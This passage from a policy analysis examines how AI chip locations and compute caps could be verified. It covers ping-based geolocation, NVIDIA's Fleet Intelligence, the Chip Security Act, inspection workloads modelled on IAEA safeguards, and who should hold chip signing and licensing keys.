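Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an assessment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. By the arithmetic above, that accuracy requires a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, including any signing time the verifier can't subtract, so the landmark would have to be practically in the same city. Typical results are coarser. The outline cites research that located devices in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and US research that needed 450 landmarks for similar precision.

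For most countries, locating a chip to within 100 km is enough to tell which country it is in, except near borders. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, which has many data centres, is about 15 miles from the centre of Singapore, so even at its best the method might not show which of the two countries a chip was in. It also cannot reliably distinguish between neighbouring data centres, so a state could move chips from a declared site to an undeclared one across town without changing the readings much. To catch this, the verifier would have to count chips on site.

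A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running regional services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious gap for the two powers because they fear evasion through rented computing, and a rented chip stays where it should be. They can use the check to identify which government to ask about the chip, but they would need customer records or reports of what the chip was doing to learn whether anyone had broken the cap.

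Chips that are switched off or disconnected can't answer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that timing reveals little about chips while they are being shipped or stored, which is when smugglers often divert them. Once the chips are running, firewalls block outside pings by default, so each owner has to let the landmarks' pings through. Some owners will have good reasons to refuse. A data centre handling military or intelligence work may have no connection to the outside world, and its government is unlikely to add one for a foreign verifier. Such a site would need inspections instead.

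IAPS suggests investigating chips that stop responding or whose readings suddenly change. This does not help with chips that never enrolled.

### How it compares with other methods

The most thorough comparison is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They assessed whether five kinds of method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers satellite positioning (GPS), methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to, and ping-based checks.

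Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, as Feldgoise told Tavenner, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. GPS can be accurate to a few metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for timing methods according to IAPS, but GPS signals don't reach well into data centres, and faking them can cost as little as $200. Video has also become easier to fake, and Avellar warns that a host could show an inspector AI-generated footage.

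CSET's researchers next compared the costs of the two remaining methods, physical inspections and ping-based checks. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. CSET also expects ping-based checks to scale better, because each extra chip adds only a few more messages, while inspectors have to visit more sites.

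The result holds across 10 million scenarios, but they all come from one model, and varying its inputs does not test its structure. The simulation also counted only diverted chips, which favours the cheaper method. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also notice a broken seal, an opened case or a hall full of undeclared chips. For two powers trying to enforce a cap, inspections are probably worth more than the comparison implies, though still too expensive to use everywhere.

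CSET recommends using pings to find suspicious cases and inspectors to follow them up. It also thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings of location checks. It expects such checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at what it calls a "feasible but non-trivial cost".

CSET recommends that a single entity keep track of where each chip should be and verify that it is there, because chips often change hands several times and each new owner might fail to report where they went. It suggests that the landmarks be run by a trusted third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls. CSET has studied the costs most closely, and it recommends a central body even when the checks are cheap and one government is checking its own country's exports.

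### What the landmarks would cost

Two cost estimates credited to IAPS seem to conflict. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Over four years, the total would be $10 million to $50 million, at least ten times the earlier estimate.

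Transformer explains the difference by treating the $1 million as the cost of the firmware update alone, with the servers extra, but the 2024 paper describes it as the cost of setting up and maintaining a whole system. More likely, the two estimates cover networks of different sizes. At $25,000 per server per year, $1 million pays for 40 server-years, or ten landmarks for four years, with nothing left for software. Ten landmarks could not cover every major data centre region in the world, but they might be enough to show that chips are not in one particular country, which is the narrower problem that the 2024 paper considers ready to solve. In support of this reading, AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy globally, and that a network aimed at countries of concern could be smaller and cheaper.

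The price per server may also be too high. A demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud service, and both Transformer and the outline expect that operators could rent existing machines instead of installing new ones. The larger network is the relevant one for an agreement with hosts on several continents, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is a reasonable working range.

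Avellar notes that the US administration requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year. Even the top of the range would be under 3% of that amount. It is harder to estimate how the total changes when a new state joins. The division below is an inference from the procedure.

| Cost | Who can share it | What a new territory adds |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware that lets chips answer landmarks | Every partner using that manufacturer's chips | Nothing, unless it uses another manufacturer's |
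| Software that turns timings into areas | All partners | Nothing |
| Landmarks | Neighbouring partners | New servers where existing ones are too far away |
| Calibration | Partners in the same region | Measurements of local networks, with regular updates |
| Access through firewalls | Nobody | Arrangements with each site, and sometimes with internet providers |
| Records of where each chip should be | Nobody | A list for the new host |
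| Suspicious readings | Nobody | Staff to follow them up |

Splitting the cost of the whole network evenly among forty-two states gives about $60,000 to $300,000 a year for each. A second rough estimate, based on area, is similar. If 80 landmarks cover Europe, each serves about 127,000 square kilometres, so a country the size of Malaysia would need three, or about fifteen at the density of the American study. These would cost between $75,000 and $375,000 a year. AI Frontiers describes a smuggling case in which more than 8,000 chips were worth $300 million. At that price, the 20,000 chips of a typical host in the earlier examples would be worth roughly $750 million, so its landmarks would cost at most about 0.05% of the value of its chips each year.

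Individual hosts differ widely from the averages. A new member in Western Europe might need no new landmarks, because its neighbours' landmarks would already be close enough. A host with few network connections, or one that borders a restricted country, would need more. According to the outline, internet providers in some places send even domestic traffic abroad and back, which makes local chips look far away until someone has studied the routes. The extra cost of a partner therefore depends mostly on its location and the quality of its networks, and little on how many members joined before it.

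This assumes that the members accept one set of landmarks. If the two powers each insist on their own, the cost of the servers doubles. The outline describes a design that still gives correct results when some landmarks are run dishonestly, which might let rivals share a network that neither fully controls. They would still need to agree on how many landmarks each could run and where to put them, and a host would have to accept pings from both sides' landmarks.

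### What NVIDIA has put into use

The nearest thing to a working system is Fleet Intelligence, a tool NVIDIA announced in December 2025. It could indicate which country a customer's chips were in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). At the time, NVIDIA would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, and marketed it mainly as a way for customers to manage their equipment. The tool is free, displays a customer's GPUs around the world, monitors their condition and uses cryptography to check their integrity, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

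On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are companies that rent out GPUs, often as their main business. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. NVIDIA will also keep checking shipments at customers' sites.

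A deployment of a hundred thousand GPUs is far beyond a laboratory demonstration, but it is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have moved into China in two years, and an eighth of the 800,000 that forty hosts with 20,000 chips each would have. Customers have so far installed the tool by choice, and those who do are presumably not the ones most likely to divert chips. The new requirement should bring in a less cooperative group, but Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA has not given a start date, listed the chips covered or explained what will happen to a provider that declines. The tool's attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's recent generations of GPU.

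It is also uncertain how Fleet Intelligence locates a chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it uses server data and communication delays. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't describe the method. If the location comes mostly from the customer's own server data, a dishonest customer could falsify it much more easily than a timed reply to an independent landmark. NVIDIA also has a conflict of interest because it both sells the chips and provides the check, which is the kind of conflict CSET wanted to avoid by using a third party.

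Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government would have to work together. He also said he believed NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, which is the kind of belief that location checks are supposed to supplement with evidence.

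### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require something similar from every company that exports such chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House the same month. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation.

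The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is more flexible. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, rather than the original 180 days, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a mechanism on covered chips that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted them, as far as practicable and with techniques that are feasible at the time. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the buyer's site and ping-based checks would both qualify, and the Commerce Department would choose between them. The audit option gives a disconnected data centre a way to comply.

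The chip industry has opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, joined other trade bodies in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full technical review first, Transformer reports. In March 2026 the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, replied in November that NVIDIA's own staff had told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Foster remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But Foster's account fits the other evidence. The H100 demonstration worked,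 CSET judged the method feasible, and within three weeks of the interview NVIDIA announced that it would require its own location checks. The association's complaint that the method is "untested" is fairer, since nobody has run a ping-based system at full scale against people trying hard to defeat it.

People also disagree about how long it would take. Some critics say that major changes to a chip's design need two or three years. James Petrie, whose metering proposal came up earlier, answered that NVIDIA's processors already contain the necessary key, so the change is mostly to firmware. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. Rehman complains instead that a year is too long. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, letting a host move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

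A commercial objection may carry more weight with Congress. Foreign buyers might distrust chips that report their location, as Chinese authorities already do, and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). The group also expects verification to let American companies export more, because without it BIS has to choose between restricting exports broadly and letting many chips slip through.

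Martin spoke to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies NVIDIA systems in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new requirements "another hurdle" but said he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. This is only one company, but it shows why a host might accept monitoring it would otherwise resent.

By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing. In July, legislators had moved to put it and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, a step that Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described as a new escalation in the technological rivalry with China. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval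 needed to attach them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. As of 4 December the final text had not appeared, and its terms could still differ from the committee's version.

### Checks that run in one direction

In all these schemes, the United States checks chips that American companies have sold to others. The committee's text applies to chips exported to a foreign country or moved within one, so a chip in Virginia would never have to respond to a landmark's ping. Malaysia would get no right to ping American data centres in return. The American government can impose these terms because it controls access to chips that buyers want and can deny them to any buyer who refuses the terms.

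An agreement between two rival powers would have to let each check where the other's chips are. The United States would need to let foreign landmarks contact chips on its territory, open its firewalls to them and supply a list of where the chips should be. The servers would cost roughly the same as before. The evidence from export controls doesn't indicate whether any American government would agree to these terms, or whether the other power would. The other power could not be expected to rely on landmarks run by a contractor that BIS had certified.

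An export official can treat an odd reading as a lead and send someone to look. Under a verification agreement, the same reading might prompt an accusation against another government, which would dispute the calibration, blame a faulty cable or claim that the accuser had tampered with the landmark. The parties would need to agree in advance on what counts as a suspicious reading and who may investigate it.

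Avellar suggests that export controls offer a chance to test methods that could later support international AI agreements. They can test the technical side, including accuracy, false alarms and the cost of covering a new region. The test is fairly realistic for the forty hosts, since most of them buy their chips from abroad and would be checked by a more powerful state under either export controls or an agreement. It is much less realistic for the two powers, because each would rely on evidence from hardware that the other might have designed.

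## The work each new partner still requires from people

With signed reports and landmarks in place, the two powers could use software to check which chips a new host has declared and roughly where they are. Officials would still have to negotiate access, count the chips, deal with any too old to attest, look for hidden ones, follow up alarms and respond to violations. Tasks that grow with the number of states add work for every new partner, however few chips it has, while tasks that grow with the number of sites or alarms add little for a small partner. The table shows what the amount of work in each task mainly depends on, inferred from what the task involves.

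| Task | What the cost mainly grows with | Could two verifiers share the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating scope and access | States | Yes, if both accept the same text |
| Baseline inventory | Sites | Yes, if they inspect together |
| Older chips | Sites and old chips, mostly once | Yes, if both trust the added devices or seals |
| Undeclared chips and sites | States | Satellite images easily, secret intelligence only in part |
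| Missing or odd reports | Alarms | Yes, if one accepts the other's inquiry |
| Response to a violation | Serious cases | The facts, but not the decision |

Nuclear safeguards offer the best evidence on how much of this work machines can take over. The IAEA uses these checks to confirm that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It has used cameras, seals and remote sensors for decades, and as of June 2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states (*Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025).

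### Negotiating scope and access

A new host has to agree which chips are covered, which buildings inspectors may enter, how much notice they must give and what they may look at. A standard text saves the parties from starting afresh, but states can still be slow to sign. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model "additional protocol", which gives inspectors access to more information and places. By 2025, 144 of the 191 states had brought one into force.

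Correcting a standard text can take just as long. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual procedures. The original version, from 1974, also suspended the duty to report what material the state had. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided this was a weakness and revised the text, but each state had to agree to the change. In June 2025, 13 states still had the old version, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them.

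Hosts can also revoke access. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, which "directly and seriously affected" verification there, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024). Officials would therefore have to keep negotiating access for as long as the agreement lasts.

The two powers could halve the number of agreements by offering each host a single one that covers both powers. They would first have to agree on the wording with each other, and each host would then have to admit inspectors from both.

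### The baseline inventory

The baseline inventory is the first count of a partner's chips and sites, which verifiers compare with later reports. In nuclear safeguards, the state submits an initial report, the IAEA verifies it, and later reports and inspections keep it up to date. Under an AI agreement, the partner could similarly list its sites and the public key of every chip, and software would confirm that each listed chip can sign a report. Inspectors would then visit to check what the signatures can't show, mainly whether the sites hold chips the partner left off the list.

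If an inspector can check one eight-chip server every five minutes, checking all 20,000 chips at a large site would take about 26 working days. Checking a random sample of 300 servers, like the samples used to look for tampering, would take about three days whatever the size of the site. With sampling, the work therefore depends mostly on the number of sites. A host with all its chips in one hall would take much less time to check than a host with the same number of chips spread across fifty buildings.

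The inventory would go out of date quickly. If chips stay useful for 2.7 to 3.9 years, as Petrie and Aarne estimate, a host with 20,000 chips replaces between 5,000 and 7,400 of them each year. Software can enrol the new ones. But a retired chip usually still works, so someone has to confirm that its owner destroyed it or sold it to a buyer who has declared it.

Manufacturers' sales records would be a useful cross-check because they show how many chips a host's companies have bought. If only one of the two powers is a supplier state, the other would probably want to see those records for itself before accepting a baseline that depended on them. Otherwise the two could share the work by sending a joint team, which would also spare the host a second visit.

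### Chips too old to attest

Any host that has bought chips over several years will have some that can't produce a suitable report. Even NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence attests only the company's recent chip generations. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that states may have to replace insecure chips or attach external devices to them. A network tap could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator says the chips are doing. Sensors could instead measure something like power use, and analysts would use the readings to estimate how much computing took place.

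Both kinds of device could be fitted to existing chips, but somebody would have to make them, convince both powers that they were safe and install them in each data centre. The sensors would probably also require a separate trusted cluster of chips, where verifiers could re-run parts of the declared work.

A host could instead put its old chips in storage under seal. The IAEA has long experience with seals and verified more than 24,000 of them in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors used to send many seals to headquarters for checking, but the IAEA is gradually replacing these with a type they can check on site. One seal on a storeroom door could cover thousands of chips, but the owner would lose the use of the chips and might expect compensation.

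Most of this work arises once, when a state joins, and the amount should fall over time. A state that joined several years after manufacturers had adopted suitable chips would have few older chips still in use. Retired chips would remain a problem, because they would give anyone who wanted to build an undeclared data centre a cheap source of hardware.

### Searching for what a host has not declared

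The IAEA's experience suggests that the search for undeclared activity is the slowest of these tasks. The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material unless the state has an additional protocol. In 2023, 136 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 74 of them, the same number as the year before, and had not finished checking the other 62 for undeclared activity. In 2024 it reached that conclusion for 75 states, adding only Morocco, and 61 evaluations were still open.

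The IAEA has to do much of this work separately for every state. A group of specialists studies how the state could make a weapon and how long each route would take, then plans the checks accordingly. Several levels of management then review the plan. In the year to June 2025, the agency used its latest method to produce new plans for three states and update the plans for twelve more. Once it has reached the full conclusion for a state, it can inspect the declared facilities there less often. A partner in an AI agreement might likewise be most expensive in its first years.

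Harack and colleagues argue for combining several methods because each is imperfect and a good combination makes up for their weaknesses. Satellites and intelligence agencies can observe the broad pattern of a state's investment in computing and electricity without its cooperation, but they can't reliably show what its chips are computing. Attestation can eventually provide detail about known chips but can't reveal unknown ones.

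*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification. Three are technical and use security features in the chip, network taps and sensors. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, but several are worth building because they are largely independent, so a trick that defeats one should not defeat the rest. The layers that rely on people could start soonest because they don't need new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

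Using several detection methods helps much more if their failures are independent. If three methods each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden data centre within a year, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would find it 87.5% of the time. If they always failed together, perhaps because the host had hidden the chips inside a military base, the chance would still be 50%.

The difficulty of the search also depends on how small a site can be and still matter. The RAND paper covers thousands of chips running for several months, which would take a lot of power and a fair number of staff. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. The search would then have to include small sites, which could be hidden in far more buildings.

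Two verifiers could easily buy the same satellite images. Secret intelligence is harder to share, because an agency that reveals what it knows may also reveal how it found out. According to the RAND paper, third parties also have difficulty verifying such evidence. A smaller member with no intelligence service of its own might have to trust a larger power's account.

### Investigating alarms

Suppose the two powers monitor 100,000 chips, each of which reports once a day, and 0.01% of reports fail for innocent reasons. At this error rate, which is illustrative, there would be 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. The forty hosts in the earlier examples, with 800,000 chips between them, would produce 80 a day. The table shows how many people would be needed if people investigated every alarm and each worked 220 days a year.

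| Work per alarm | Staff for 100,000 chips | Staff for 800,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2 | 17 |
| One day | 17 | 133 |
| A four-day site visit by one inspector | 66 | 531 |

At four days each, the alarms from 100,000 chips would take 14,600 days a year. The IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field worldwide in 2023. Recruiting so many inspectors quickly would also be hard. The agency's introductory course lasts six months, and 11 new inspectors completed it in the year to June 2025.

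The true error rate could easily be higher than 0.01%. The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9% of the time, measured as failures per use. That is an excellent record for equipment with built-in redundancy and regular maintenance, but a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 100 alarms a day from 100,000 chips.

Software can remove many of these alarms by repeating the check. If failures were random and unrelated, a chip would fail twice in a row only once in 100 million attempts, or about once every 1,000 days across all 100,000 chips. But a broken chip will fail every time. If 2% of the chips broke each year, that would leave five or six real failures a day. The host could keep the dead chips for inspectors to count on their next visit, which would replace thousands of separate inquiries with a few visits per site.

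This arrangement would let a host cheat on a small scale. A chip that the host reports as broken in January and presents in March could have been working elsewhere in between. With visits every three months, up to about 500 of the 100,000 chips could be missing this way without exceeding the expected number of breakdowns. The two powers might accept that because the violations they fear most involve thousands of chips.

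Many innocent failures would also happen together, because a faulty network switch or a bad software update affects every chip that depends on it. If the same 3,650 alarms came as one event a month, each affecting about 300 chips at one site, there would be only 12 inquiries a year, but each would be harder to dismiss. A site with 20,000 chips would average two random failures a day and would see ten or more in a day only about once in 59 years. The software would immediately flag 300 chips that stopped reporting, but a person would have to find out whether a switch had failed or someone had removed 38 servers. A host that planned to remove servers might arrange a power cut to hide the removal.

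The verifiers could ask the host to explain each cluster, then check whether the same chips came back and visit if they did not. CSET has similarly proposed using location checks to decide where inspectors go. A shared office could handle the inquiries for both powers, but a power that suspected the other of protecting a friendly host would want its own people there.

### Deciding what follows a violation

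When an inquiry finds something serious, officials have to decide whether the evidence justifies an accusation, how much of it to reveal and what penalty to impose. A state that is breaking the rules may refuse a check that would expose it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could define such a refusal as a violation, and that other parties could presume the state was hiding a more serious one. This would make some decisions easier, because showing that a state turned inspectors away is much simpler than showing what its chips were computing.

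Resolving a suspected violation could still take years. In 2007 an attack destroyed a building in Syria that the IAEA considers very likely to have been an undeclared nuclear reactor. In June 2011 the agency's board voted to call on Syria to remedy its non-compliance urgently. In August 2023 the Director General was still reporting that no new information had changed the agency's assessment of the building.

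Iran shows what can happen when inspectors lose access. The IAEA (2026) reported in June 2026 that it had stopped all field verification there in February because of a military conflict, and had since carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant. By June, it had gone nearly a year without verifying Iran's declared enriched uranium. A board resolution text from the IAEA (2026) treats that gap as a matter of compliance with Iran's safeguards agreement.

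Cases like these are rare, and the work they require depends little on the number of chips. Two verifiers could agree on the facts and still disagree about the response, particularly if the host were an ally of one of them. Without a common body to decide, each power could act as soon as it was convinced, but neither could commit the other to act.

### What remote monitoring has saved

Many of the IAEA's cameras, radiation sensors and electronic seals send their readings to headquarters or a regional office. The IAEA says this spares inspectors from collecting data at facilities and shows early when equipment is deteriorating. In Ukraine, monitoring equipment has helped the agency track nuclear material at places that inspectors have struggled to reach during the war.

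The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved a modest amount of inspection time in 2010, about 277 person-days. By 2023 the agency was monitoring 165 facilities remotely, but its inspectors still spent 14,302 days in the field that year. Its workload has been growing, so the number of days might have been higher without the equipment. NEI Magazine reports more than 14,500 days for 2021, but over 2,100 of those were spent in pandemic quarantine.

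IAEA inspectors still carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 and collected nearly 1,000 samples, Xinhua reports. They also travel to compare facilities with their declared designs and to look for undeclared activity. Other work has moved to the office, where people have to review images from nearly 1,400 cameras. The IAEA has authorised image-recognition software for this review at seven facilities in Canada and says it saves substantial time.

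The equipment is a large expense too. In June 2025 the agency's safeguards department had about 55,600 items, which had cost over €259 million and were in use at headquarters and in 59 states. It expects that from the late 2020s replacements will cost more than states have contributed in the past.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the fieldwork a new partner might need. The IAEA visited more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. If it spent about as many days in the field as in 2023, it averaged roughly 11 days per location, including travel and rest. At that rate, a host with ten data centres would take 110 days a year, and forty such hosts would take 4,400, a little under a third of the IAEA's total field days. The effort would be very uneven across hosts. Of the IAEA's 191 states, more than half have small quantities protocols, and the agency keeps equipment in fewer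 than a third. Many members of an AI agreement might likewise have few data centres worth visiting.

Declared AI chips should be easier to monitor than declared uranium, because a chip can sign reports with a key that identifies it. For uranium, the IAEA has to use cameras and seals and measure samples. If attestation became secure enough, it might therefore replace a larger share of routine visits than remote monitoring has for uranium.

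Undeclared chips could be harder to find than undeclared nuclear work. Nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can detect later, as they did at undeclared locations in Iran. Computing leaves no comparable trace once the chips are gone, although a large data centre is easy to notice while it is running. Inspectors would also have less time to act. The IAEA classes a route to a weapon as "near term" if it would take two years or less, whereas a prohibited training run might be over in a few months. Annual visits would be too infrequent to catch one in progress.

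The IAEA's record is a much better guide to checking the forty hosts than to checking the two powers, because the agency has never had to verify the whole nuclear programme of a leading nuclear power. The five states that the non-proliferation treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons accept safeguards voluntarily, and the agency applies them only at selected facilities.

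## Deciding who holds the keys

The members must settle whose signatures count before software or inspectors can check a partner's chips. The private key inside each chip signs only that chip's reports. Other keys control which chips' reports verifiers accept, which software the chips run, which rules the chips apply and whether they work at all. A different party could hold each of these keys, and misusing each would do different damage.

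### Four powers

A dishonest certifier could sign certificates for keys stored on ordinary computers, as if they belonged to genuine chips. A host could then hide 20,000 real chips and declare 20,000 imaginary ones that appear idle in every daily report. Inspectors would discover this as soon as they tried to count the chips, so the fraud works only where inspections are rare. A certifier could also refuse to certify a disfavoured state's chips, which would make honest reports fail. A certifier could not see what any chip was doing or stop it from working.

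Signing firmware is a much greater power. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100 checks the signature on its firmware when it starts. Whoever can sign that firmware could approve a version that undercounts operations, leaks data or ruins the chip. Attestation offers some protection, since the bad version's hash would not match the verifier's reference values. But that protection disappears if the signer also supplies the reference values, as NVIDIA does today, and attestation can't undo damage already done to a host's chips.

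A rule might cap any training run at 10²⁶ operations. With today's chips, the verifier applies the rule when deciding which reports to accept. In the FlexHEG design, the secure processor beside each chip could apply it directly, so anyone able to change the rules could raise the cap for some chips or slow others down. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a group of states that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one rival. This power is separate from firmware signing only if the designers keep it separate, because someone who can replace all the software can also rewrite the rules.

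A chip keeps computing after its certificate is revoked, but verifiers stop believing its reports, so a wrongful revocation makes an honest host look like a cheat. Disabling a chip would stop it computing, but this is difficult to do remotely because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block any command to stop. The only reliable method is a licence that expires unless somebody renews it. A thief who stole the licensing key could keep smuggled chips running. If the authority lost the key and had no copy, every chip would stop when its current licence ran out.

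A hacker, or a government that coerces a key holder, can produce signatures that look exactly like voluntary ones. The damage lasts longer if the chips cannot change which keys they trust. In James Petrie's metering design, as Ansari describes it, the manufacturer permanently wires the public keys for checking licences into each security block. If someone copied a matching private key, no update could make existing chips reject licences signed with it.

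### Comparing the possible holders

The table compares six possible holders. Its entries are inferences from how the procedures work, since no published source makes the comparison.

| Holder | Cost of a new partner | Point of failure | Who gains leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Almost nothing if the partner already buys its chips | One company's staff and key store | The company, and any government that can give it orders |
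| Supplier state | Little technical work, but the partner must accept foreign control | One government agency | The supplier state, over every importer |
| Host state | New keys to trust and new firmware to review for each host | The party with the most reason to cheat | The host, over its verifiers |
| Each pair separately | Another set of keys, and agreement with everyone else who relies on the same chips | Any partner that rejects an update | Each partner over the other |
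| Group with a threshold signature | Almost nothing if the partner doesn't want a key, a renegotiation if it does | Enough holders colluding, refusing or losing their keys | Any coalition large enough to act or block |
| International body | A seat and some staff time | The body's staff and key store | Whoever controls its votes and appointments |

The chipmaker already holds most of these powers, and leaving them there would cost least. Forty hosts that buy from NVIDIA anyway might accept this. A rival of the United States probably would not, because the American government could order NVIDIA to sign something. Giving the keys to the supplier state would only make that control more obvious.

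A host state is a poor choice to certify chips or sign firmware, since it could use either power to hide a violation. It is better suited to issuing licences. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that need a licence from the government of the country where they are meant to operate. This would help that government prevent misuse at home, but would also give it more power over its own companies.

If each pair of states holds its own keys, firmware is hard to update. A chip runs one version at a time, and everyone who relies on its reports has to accept that version. If forty-two states all check one another, each chip has forty-one foreign verifiers, any of which could reject an update, and a new member would add another. In practice, the separate bilateral deals would work like one agreement in which every member had a veto. A host could run different versions on chips reserved for different partners,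 but a cap on training applies to all its chips, so every partner would want to check all of them.

This problem mostly goes away if only the two powers do the checking. The two powers and the host are then the only states that have to accept the firmware on a given chip, however many other hosts join. Pairwise arrangements also work well for partners' requests. Once everyone has accepted the firmware, one partner could request a total of operations and another a location, and the chip could send each response separately. Certificates are also easy to share, much as governments share the keys that verify one another's passports.

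### A three-of-five example

A group can hold a power jointly through a threshold signature, which is valid only if at least *k* of *n* key holders take part. In a simple procedure from Petrie and Aarne, the device stores a list of authorised signers and their public keys. When an update arrives, the device computes its hash and checks the signatures, ignoring anyone not on the list and counting each signer only once. It accepts the update as soon as it finds *k* valid signatures.

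Suppose five states hold keys, and any three can approve a change. A and B are the two powers, and C, D and E are hosts. Ten different groups of three could approve a change. Blocking one also takes three states, because if only two refuse, the other three can still sign. In general, when *k* of *n* keyholders must approve, blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) So A and B together could not prevent the three hosts from changing the rules on the powers' own chips.

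If two states lose their keys, the other three can still act, and a thief with two keys can do nothing without a third. But A and B are unlikely to accept a rule that lets the three hosts outvote them. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to negotiate something close to a veto for themselves. The rule could instead require A, B and at least one host. Only three of the ten possible groups of three could then act. Either A or B could block a change alone, and the three hosts could block one together.

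Now a sixth state, F, joins and asks for a key. The members have to decide whether to change the threshold as well.

| Rule | Smallest groups that can act | Refusals needed to block | Could two groups with no member in common both act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 3 | No |
| 3 of 6 | 20 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 of 6 | 15 | 3 | No |
| 5 of 6 | 6 | 2 | No |

If the threshold stayed at three, A, B and C could approve one update while D, E and F approved another, and different chips would follow different rules. Requiring four of six signatures avoids this, because any two groups of four share at least two members. It also keeps the number of members needed to block an update at three. Each existing member still loses some influence. If every other member is equally likely to sign or refuse, the chance that one member's signature decides the outcome falls from 37.5% to about 31%.

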